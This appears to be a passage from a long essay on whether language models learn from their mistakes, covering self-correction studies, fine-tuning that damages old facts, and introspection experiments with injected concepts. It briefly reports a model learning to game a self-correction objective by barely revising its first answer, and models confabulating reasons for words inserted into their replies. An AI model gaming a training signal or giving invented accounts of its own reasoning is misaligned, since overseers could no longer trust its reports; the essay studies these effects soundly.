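A model can also revise an answer during a conversation, without any change to its weights. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

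Earlier researchers had reported large gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop asking the model for revisions. When Huang and colleagues did this too, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Stopping this way protects every right answer from revision and gives the model another try at every wrong one, so the experimenters are identifying the mistakes for the model. When the correct answers weren't used, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on the maths problems more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning. They also suggested that asking for a review can itself bias a model away from a good first answer.

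*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed that self-correction can be trained, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model solved a maths problem, was told there might be an error in its solution, and tried again. The message was the same whether or not the first answer was right. The last two columns give shares of all 500 test problems.

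| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Kumar and colleagues' method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The second attempt lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from the trained model leaving more of its right answers unchanged. The trained model also fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with just under 10% before training.

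Training on examples of corrected mistakes worked less well, partly because the model learned to give its best answer first and then barely change it, which scores as well on the training problems as real correction. Kumar and colleagues' method discourages this in two stages. The first stage trains the model's second answer while keeping its first answer close to the original model's. The second stage trains both answers, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

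The other reason was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and a model that has changed during training makes different ones. An experiment with computer programs shows that a model can learn to correct another model's mistakes without learning to correct its own. After training on pairs of wrong and right programs, a model repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% before training and close to the 60.6% reached with Kumar and colleagues' method. But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while their method raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

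The title of Huang and colleagues' paper no longer describes the best models well. Zhu and colleagues cite two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, as evidence that rewarding checked answers can lead a model to reflect on its own work as it writes. Calderon and colleagues' finding that models recover many encoded facts by thinking gives some support to this view, though recalling a fact is not the same as noticing an error. Language models still have trouble correcting themselves, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines what it calls their "self-correction blind spot".

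Some newer methods also use the model's own answers to decide what counts as correct. Hou and colleagues describe TTRL, which samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as right and trains the model towards it. This can improve accuracy when the most common answer is usually right. In the example of the four sampled answers, though, the most common answer is Sydney. The advantages become 0.5 for each Sydney and −0.5 for Canberra and Melbourne, and one step raises the probability of Sydney, which is wrong, from 0.6 to 0.87, even though the procedure has worked as designed.

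### New facts that damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning a model on new facts can increase its mistakes. If mistakes came only from missing knowledge, learning new facts should reduce them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, here questions with short factual answers. The researchers identified facts that Google's PaLM 2 did not know by asking it each question many times, much as Simhi and colleagues did. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

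The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U.

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned to answer. Learning a training set made up entirely of unknown facts would therefore lower test accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Accuracy fell most with long training. After 50 passes through a set of unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of test questions about facts it had previously known very reliably. When training stopped early, before the model had learned most of the unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of those questions correctly.

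One popular explanation is that such training teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows. Another is that the new facts use up limited storage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested both against a third possibility, that new facts interfere with old ones about similar things. They taught a small Qwen model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model completely learned the countries for both groups.

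After training on a million invented places, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names looked real, but by no more than 4 when they were random labels. If the model had just learned to answer whether or not it knew, or had run out of capacity, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. With 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues also tested two mixtures of realistic names and random labels. They found that the model lost more facts about real places when its internal representations of the invented places were closer to those of real cities.

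| Form of the invented name | Similarity to real cities (1 = same direction) | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly label | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Mostly name | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains this order. Training on one prompt also changes the predictions for similar prompts, and in this simplified model the effect on an old fact is proportional to the overlap between the internal representations, or keys, of the new and old subjects. Teaching the language model that Bergadena is in Greece shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece because the two keys overlap. When the new subject is a random label, the update is just as strong, but the label's key overlaps much less with Milan's. Many small shifts can add up until the language model ranks "Greece" above "Italy"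 for Milan. Kaplan and colleagues use this account to predict which facts are most affected, not the exact size of the loss.

They also found ways to limit the damage. In a test with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points. Adding a term to the loss that keeps the model's probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself reduced the drop to about 2 points and barely slowed the learning of new facts. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, also protected the known facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones.

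Teaching a model facts it lacks can therefore cause new mistakes. If developers fine-tuned a model on the birthdays of thousands of school caretakers, it might answer questions about those birthdays correctly but start getting the birthdays of people with similar names wrong. The old dates may still be in the weights, since Kaplan and colleagues allow that some of the damage may be to recall rather than storage. A person who revises a belief about one city can also confuse it with another, but learning about a town in Greece doesn't normally make her forget where Milan is.

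### How long a correction lasts

A language model's weights do not change while people are using it, so a user's correction is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it outside the model or trains the model on it.

Hou and colleagues compare three places where a system can hold what it learns. Changing the weights takes a lot of computation, but the result is the most stable. An external memory, such as a file of notes or a database, is easy to change and easy for people to read, but the system has to find the right note each time. Information in the context is the fastest to use and the easiest to lose, because the context has a limited length and models use long contexts unevenly. Agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, often summarise their context to save space. If a summary leaves out the reason for a decision, the agent may reverse that decision.

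A system may store a note such as "The user said that the capital is Canberra" and still answer Sydney if it doesn't retrieve the note when the question is worded differently. Memory systems also need some way to handle false notes, because a user who wrongly insists on Sydney can leave a note just as easily.

Researchers call the wider problem continual learning. Its classic difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on earlier ones. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which successive rounds of fine-tuning weakened models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and others in which some of the apparent loss was recoverable. By 2026, the field had expanded from protecting old knowledge in the weights to improving whole systems. Some agents save successful procedures as reusable programs, and others rewrite their own instructions after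 feedback. One method collects skills outside the model and then trains them into its weights. Other methods update part of the weights as the model reads, so that text can still affect predictions after it has left the context.

Ordinary learning from experience is still an unsolved problem. Hou and colleagues expect longer contexts alone to reach a limit, and see agents working on long tasks as the real test. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback while in use, with their weights frozen. On some tasks, an agent that always failed without stored material usually succeeded with it, but it failed many other tasks either way.

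Developers also have a practical reason to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of weights. If the weights changed after every conversation, those documents would describe a model that no longer existed. A correction about Canberra might be harmless, but training on one fact can affect others, so nobody could be sure without testing again.

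### Minimisation and learning

Some critics deny that training is learning. The essay *How a Machine Learns and Fails* says that machine learning "learns nothing in the proper sense of the word". It argues that a program only finds a function that roughly fits past pairs of inputs and outputs, then applies that function to new inputs. The essay also quotes Dan McQuillan's claim that machine learning does not really learn and is "simply mathematical minimisation".

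The critics are right that minimising something is not enough for learning. A hanging chain settles into the shape with the least potential energy, and nobody thinks it has learned that shape. Pulling the chain aside repeatedly doesn't make it better at anything. A language model, however, changes because of the text it processes, keeps the change, and gets better at predicting text it has never processed. Describing training as minimisation is accurate, but it doesn't rule out describing it as learning too.

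Much animal learning also seems to be driven by errors, without reflection. In the model of conditioning that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, a dog's expectation of food after a bell changes in proportion to the difference between the food it gets and the food it expected. The pretraining step in the earlier example is similar, since Canberra's score rose by 0.7, the difference between 1 and the predicted 0.3. People learn some skills without reflection too. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new conscious memories. Over three days, he practised tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he made fewer and fewer errors, though he didn't remember having done it before.

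Molaison could presumably notice each slip of the pencil, and he retained the improvement, but he could not later recognise the earlier mistakes as his. Requiring all four steps for learning in the proper sense seems too strict, because it would exclude his progress. The similarity does have limits. Rescorla and Wagner's rule describes how an expectation changes, but it doesn't show that the brain uses gradient descent. Animals also go on learning throughout their lives, and their errors have consequences for them. Still, these differences don't support the claim that a process driven by error signals can't be learning.

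The critics have a better case against the phrase "learning from mistakes". When we praise a person for it, we usually mean that she understood what went wrong and would handle similar cases differently for that reason. Pretraining involves no such understanding. Reinforcement learning may produce a model that checks its work, but each training update only makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

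### One learner or several

Learning from a mistake requires the one who made it to be the one who benefits. With people, this is rarely in doubt. It is less clear with a language model, because a training step replaces one set of weights with another, and developers can keep both and run them side by side.

It seems reasonable to count a model as the same learner through a gradual series of updates if each stage grows out of the one before and keeps most of its abilities. Requiring the weights to stay the same would mean that no model ever learns, since every update changes them. That is too demanding, because a brain also changes physically when a person learns. By the first standard, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital early in reinforcement learning and "Canberra" later has learned from its own mistakes in a modest sense.

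Suppose instead that a user corrects a chatbot in March and the company adds the conversation to its training data. If the company fine-tunes the existing model and the model answers correctly in June, the case resembles Molaison's, because the model has improved but has no memory of the error. If the company trains a new model from random weights, the new model has learned from an old model's mistake, as a student can learn from a predecessor's. The company may have learned from its own mistake, since it noticed the complaint, accepted that its product was at fault and changed what it did next.

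Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent. If so, the agent that said "Sydney" ended with the conversation in March and can't learn from later fine-tuning of the same weights. If the learner is instead the model that all the conversations share, fine-tuning it on a correction from one conversation can improve its answers in later ones.

Developers can also merge models by adding together the changes that separate training runs made to the same original weights. Suppose one copy of a model learned to stop naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, and another learned to count letters correctly. A merged model might do both without going through either training run. It would be a continuation of both copies, and it is not obvious whose mistakes it would have learned from.

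## Whether a model represents the limits of its own knowledge

A careful assistant answers "I don't know" when asked for the caretaker's birthday. Post-training that rewards abstention can produce that answer, but so could a rule that gives it to every question about a birthday. The answer alone doesn't show whether anything in the model represents the date as missing, or whether the model represents itself as lacking that knowledge.

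A self-model is a system's representation of itself, including what it knows and where its knowledge ends. People use the term for different things. Sometimes they mean only an internal signal that a fact is unknown. A car's fuel light is this kind of signal. It comes on when the tank is nearly empty, but the car has no representation of itself. Sometimes they mean a representation that is about the system itself, as when someone thinks "I've forgotten her birthday". Sometimes they mean a self-description that stays the same across situations, as when a man tells both colleagues and strangers that he is bad with dates. A system can have one of these without the others, as the man may keep saying this long after he has become good with dates.

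### Signals that a fact is unknown

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The predictions worked well on questions like those in training but were less well calibrated on new kinds of question. The predicted probability also rose when the prompt included a text containing the answer, so it didn't depend only on how hard the question looked.

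*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into separate features. Across films, cities, athletes and songs, some features became active at names the model knew facts about, and others at names it did not know. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to make this distinction. Strengthening the unknown-name features made a chat model refuse questions it could answer, while strengthening the known-name features made it invent answers. The features came from the model before post-training, which suggests that post-training used a distinction the model already made.

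Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

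The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. When the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he had no part in. It probably recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal even though it could not recall any paper he had written. A model might invent a birthday for a school caretaker named Michael Jordan for the same reason.

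The signal therefore seems to track whether a name is familiar more closely than whether the model knows the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, observes that this mechanism appears to run separately from the ones that retrieve facts about the name, so a model can use it without checking what it has stored. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite the psychologist Asher Koriat's work showing that people's judgements about their own memory can also rest on cues such as familiarity instead of access to the memory itself. Familiarity is usually a reliable cue for a model, because a model trained on many mentions of a name has usually been trained on facts about its bearer too.

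### Measuring restraint from outside

A signal that a model doesn't know something is useful only if it changes what the model does. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to 14 models with thinking switched off. A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places and works, a quarter about events after the model's training data ended, and a quarter about real but obscure facts. For the rest, the model read a document with one value blacked out and had to give that value. After each response, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

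Restraint is the share of responses in which a model abstained or qualified its answer. A second score, avoidance, is the share of responses that were not flat falsehoods. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, counting only unqualified answers. The overall score is

0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration,

with weights that Şenol and colleagues chose because they consider flat falsehoods the most costly failure.

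| Model | Restraint | Avoidance | Calibration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Şenol and colleagues found no reliable link between how often a model declined to answer and how well calibrated it was, though their 14 models are too few to rule one out. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined more often than any other model, but its confidence was a mediocre predictor of which of its answers were right. GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly every question and had the second-best calibration.

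When a value was blacked out of a document, the models declined to give it 96.6% of the time. When it was restored, they gave it correctly 99.2% of the time, so they were not refusing everything. But a gap in a document is visible in the text, unlike a gap in a model's weights, and success with one didn't predict success with the other. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of the 14 models on the documents and tenth on the invented names.

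The models' reports of confidence are harder to interpret. The prompt instructed models to report 0 when they gave no factual answer, but they did so in only 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Two Claude models mostly reported figures such as 95 or 98, perhaps because they were rating their confidence in the decision to abstain. A model can misread a question about its confidence, as it can any other question.

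The scores are approximate. On a sample of 560 responses, two people agreed closely about which ones showed restraint, but the automatic scoring rules understated restraint by about 14 percentage points, and the gap varied between model families. The ordering was more reliable than the scores. Şenol and colleagues also make no claim about what happens inside the models, since good restraint could come from a reliable signal or from a habit of refusing questions that sound obscure.

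### Detecting a planted thought

Lindsey tested whether a model can report on its own internal states by changing them directly. He recorded Claude's hidden states after a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its hidden states and asked whether it noticed anything.

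At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an injected concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. The same patterns didn't increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't simply making it say yes.

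Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report must be accurate, must depend on the state it describes, and must do so internally, not through the model's own written words. It must also come from a representation of the state as a state of the model, not just from an urge to say "dust". This last condition separates a representation of oneself from a signal, and Lindsey says his experiments support it only indirectly.

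Later experiments found parts of the mechanism in open models. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models averaged 44% to 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. One small group of components influenced whether the model reported a change, and another influenced which position it named. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal values, the model tended to answer "none", even if the second group still carried the right position.

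*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the model denies an injected thought by default and evidence of a disturbance suppresses the denial, much as a familiar name suppresses a refusal. The default can hide much of the model's ability to detect injected thoughts. After the researchers removed the direction in the hidden states that produces refusals, detection by Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training often teaches assistants to deny having thoughts, so a denial is weak evidence that the model has nothing to report.

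The base version of the same model couldn't tell injections from ordinary trials. It claimed to detect one about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo, another model family, the ability appeared only when training began to compare better answers with worse ones. Yet *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OLMo base model could identify which of nine sentences had been altered with 89.6% accuracy. The two results are compatible because the nine-sentence test assumes that a sentence was altered, so the model only has to find it. Pretraining may be enough for a model to locate a change, while post-training may teach it when to report one.

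### A report about oneself or about something odd

Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe to locate the altered sentence from the model's hidden states. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. The probe reached 37.2% even in an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance evidently leaves an easily detected trace as it passes through the network. A model that learns to detect this trace has learned something about its internal states, but may have no wider access to its own workings.

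Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in the hidden state grow too large. Its reports would be reliable and would depend on the internal state, but nothing in the system would represent that state as its own. Every computation in a language model uses hidden states, including judging whether a film review is favourable, so using them is not enough to count as introspection.

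They also tested whether models can tell an injected concept from an odd prompt. In some trials they left the hidden states unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections much as Claude did, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. The models may have been reporting only that something was unusual.

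As with the cow taken for a horse, if a state occurs both after an injection and after a strange prompt, correlation can't show which of the two it represents. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks self-representation either, since someone can notice a thought without knowing where it came from. Zou and colleagues use a looser standard and count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their two groups of components show an extra step between the disturbance and the answer, but a threshold rule could have one too, so the dispute is still open. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can often detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content, which is another reason for caution.

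Injections are artificial, and models do less well at reporting ordinary facts about themselves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which they dismiss as mimicry of human writers. In another case, Gemini wrote a sentence, judged how adventurous it was, and correctly inferred whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, was high or low. They count this as introspection in a lightweight sense, because the temperature caused the sentence's style, which in turn caused the report.

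*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models' reports of their own temperature were no better than a random baseline or another model's predictions. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, whatever the actual setting. An outsider could make the same inference from the same sentence. Models' judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical also match their own probabilities no better than they match other models' probabilities. Fine-tuned models have done better at predicting their own behaviour, and the October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

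### The assistant as a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. The model never settled on an object during the game, so a reply such as "I was thinking of a violin" doesn't report an earlier choice.

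Post-training narrows the range of roles a model plays by giving it a default one, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states of several models that tracks how closely a model keeps to this role. Asking a model to reflect on its own workings was among the requests that tended to push it away from the role, which makes it harder to study how models describe themselves by asking them.

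The role a model plays also affects how accurate its self-reports are. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the models detected injected thoughts best when they answered as the assistant. They did somewhat worse, but still raised no false alarms, with the user and assistant roles swapped or removed. When the prompt presented the experiment as a story about an AI, or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, the models began to report thoughts that nobody had injected.

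A model's stable description of itself may still be wrong. When asked directly to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually answered that it had no such setting, unlike "traditional language models". Even a correct description does not show that the model arrived at it through introspection. Lindsey notes that a model may call itself a transformer-based language model simply because it was trained to.

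The flat claim that language models have no stable self-model is therefore out of date. Current assistants respond to signals that a name is unfamiliar, and their character stays much the same in ordinary use. The evidence that they represent their own states as their own is weaker and comes mostly from artificial tests. Nobody has yet shown a single representation that tracks what a model knows and also lets the model report it accurately wherever the question comes up.

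### Davidson on the possibility of being mistaken

The philosopher Donald Davidson argues in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. That requires grasping the difference between true and false belief, and so having the concept of belief. On this view, a system without that concept would have no beliefs, and so no false ones. If it produced the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", it would not be mistaken about the capital.

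Davidson adds an argument about surprise in *Rational Animals* (1982). Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he has to notice that his earlier belief was false, which is a thought about his own belief. He claims that nobody could have a whole stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises, though not every belief must lead to one.

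Engineers call the loss on a token its "surprisal", but pretraining involves no surprise in Davidson's sense. A training step can make Sydney less probable without the model representing that it had expected Sydney. In a conversation, a model may write "I said Sydney, but the capital is Canberra", which at least states Davidson's contrast. The introspection experiments have not settled whether the contrast plays any part inside the model or the sentence is just what usually follows a correction.

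Davidson also thought that the idea of error comes from communication. Two people react to the same thing in the world and to each other, and each learns that the other can be wrong about it. Language models are trained on many records of people correcting one another, but they didn't take part in those exchanges. Davidson would probably not have accepted the records as a substitute for taking part.

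### Other people's false beliefs

Researchers can test whether models grasp false belief by asking them about people who are wrong. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on 13,000 questions built from 500 true statements and 500 slightly altered false ones. In one task, the user says, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," and asks whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, although the belief is false. The models answered correctly for 92.1% of true beliefs but only 54.4% of false ones. When the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary instead of the user, they were right 80.7% of the time.

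A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covered 24 models. The newer ones correctly attributed false beliefs to third parties 95% of the time, but recognised the user's own false beliefs only 62.6% of the time. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did so 14.4% of the time.

Suzgun and colleagues treat these failures as a weakness in models' understanding of belief and knowledge. But a model that couldn't separate believing something from its being true should fail for both James and the user. The difference may instead come from post-training, which teaches assistants to correct users' misconceptions. A question about a user's false belief can look like a cue to do so, and the models may have understood the idea of false belief but failed to apply it when the belief was the user's. Even a perfect score would not meet Davidson's standard, though, because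 the test never requires a model to treat one of its own answers as a belief that might be false.

### Infants, monkeys and Sosa's archer

Young children are a problem for Davidson's argument. In a test published by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is out. Most three-year-olds expect Maxi to look where the chocolate is now. They don't yet reliably understand that someone can have a false belief. But a three-year-old who runs to the wrong cupboard for her own chocolate is surely mistaken about where it is. Some experiments that track infants' gaze suggest that children understand false beliefs much earlier, which would weaken this objection, but other researchers have had trouble replicating the results.

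Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. The dog might believe that the cat went up that oak, the oldest tree in sight, or the tree it climbed last time. Nothing in the dog's behaviour decides between these descriptions, so he thinks we talk of its beliefs only because it is convenient. But this doesn't show that the dog isn't mistaken, because all three descriptions put the cat in a tree where there is no cat. Function-based accounts of error, like the one that explains the frog's mistake about a pellet, also don't require the animal to have any idea of error.

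Davidson may still be right about the narrower claim that a creature has no reason to check its beliefs if it doesn't understand that they can be wrong. Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge covers both creatures that understand this and creatures that don't. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target, show skill, and hit the target because of that skill. Animal knowledge, in his terms, is a belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent view of one's own belief, including how one came to have it and whether it is reliable.

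If models have beliefs, one that answers "Canberra" because it reliably stores and recalls capitals has animal knowledge of Australia's capital. A lucky guess at the caretaker's birthday wouldn't count as knowledge of this kind, because no competence explains it. In later work Sosa adds that a good hunter also chooses which shots to take, and passes up a target that is out of range even if she might hit it. A model makes this kind of choice when it declines to answer.

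Deciding well whether to answer may not take much reflection. In an experiment that Robert Hampton published in 2001, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test for a good reward or decline it for a smaller, certain one. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they were forced to take. Critics replied that a monkey could react to a weak memory without representing it as its own, much as Singh and colleagues argue about language models. Similarly, a model that declines to answer a question about Michael Batkin may have a signal reliable enough to give it animal knowledge that the answer is missing, even if it has no reflective view of itself as a system with gaps.

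### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

A person who doesn't know the capital of Australia, and doesn't realise it, is ignorant in two ways. If ignorance is only an absence, a stone is ignorant in both ways too. The second kind counts as a lack only if the system could have registered its own ignorance and could fairly be expected to. Current assistants seem to meet both conditions, since they have signals that can stop an answer and their developers train them to stop when they don't know it. When such a model invents a birthday for a caretaker called Michael Jordan, it lacks the date and also fails to register that it doesn't know it.

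Whether the model is wrong about its own knowledge depends on what the familiar-name signal represents. If the signal means "this name is familiar", it is correct, and the error is that it suppresses the refusal. If it means "the answer is available", it is false, and the model has misrepresented what it knows. The second reading fits how assistants are trained somewhat better, because developers reward them for declining when they don't have the answer, not when a name is rare. But the first reading explains more simply why the signal existed before post-training.

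Neither reading requires the model to have a stable self-description, only one signal that is wrong about one question. A stable self-description matters for more general self-knowledge, such as a model knowing that it tends to invent details about people with famous names. A model can easily write that language models do this, because its training text discusses it at length. To know this about itself, it would also have to apply the description to its own case. Gemini failed to do that when it correctly explained what temperature does but denied having a temperature setting.

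### Owning an answer

Owning a mistake requires both admitting that an answer was false and recognising it as one's own. The training procedures leave out the second step. Lindsey tested it by asking Claude Opus 4.1 which word a sentence brought to mind, then writing an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment with the concept of bread injected into the hidden states for the earlier sentence, as though the model had been thinking of bread all along. The model apologised less often and sometimes made up a reason for its choice. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect.

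The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier internal state, not just the label in the transcript. This check is easy to fool, but people are also easy to fool about their own choices. In experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, were handed the other photograph by sleight of hand, and often explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected.

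The check may also show only whether a model would have given an answer, which is usually but not always the same as whether it did. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. Suppose one model answers "Sydney" when a user asks for Australia's capital, and the developer then hands the conversation to a second model. The second model computes its own hidden states for every word of the transcript. If those states make "Canberra" the more likely answer, the second model may correctly report that it didn't write "Sydney". If they make "Sydney" more likely, it may report the mistake as its own, although the first model made it.
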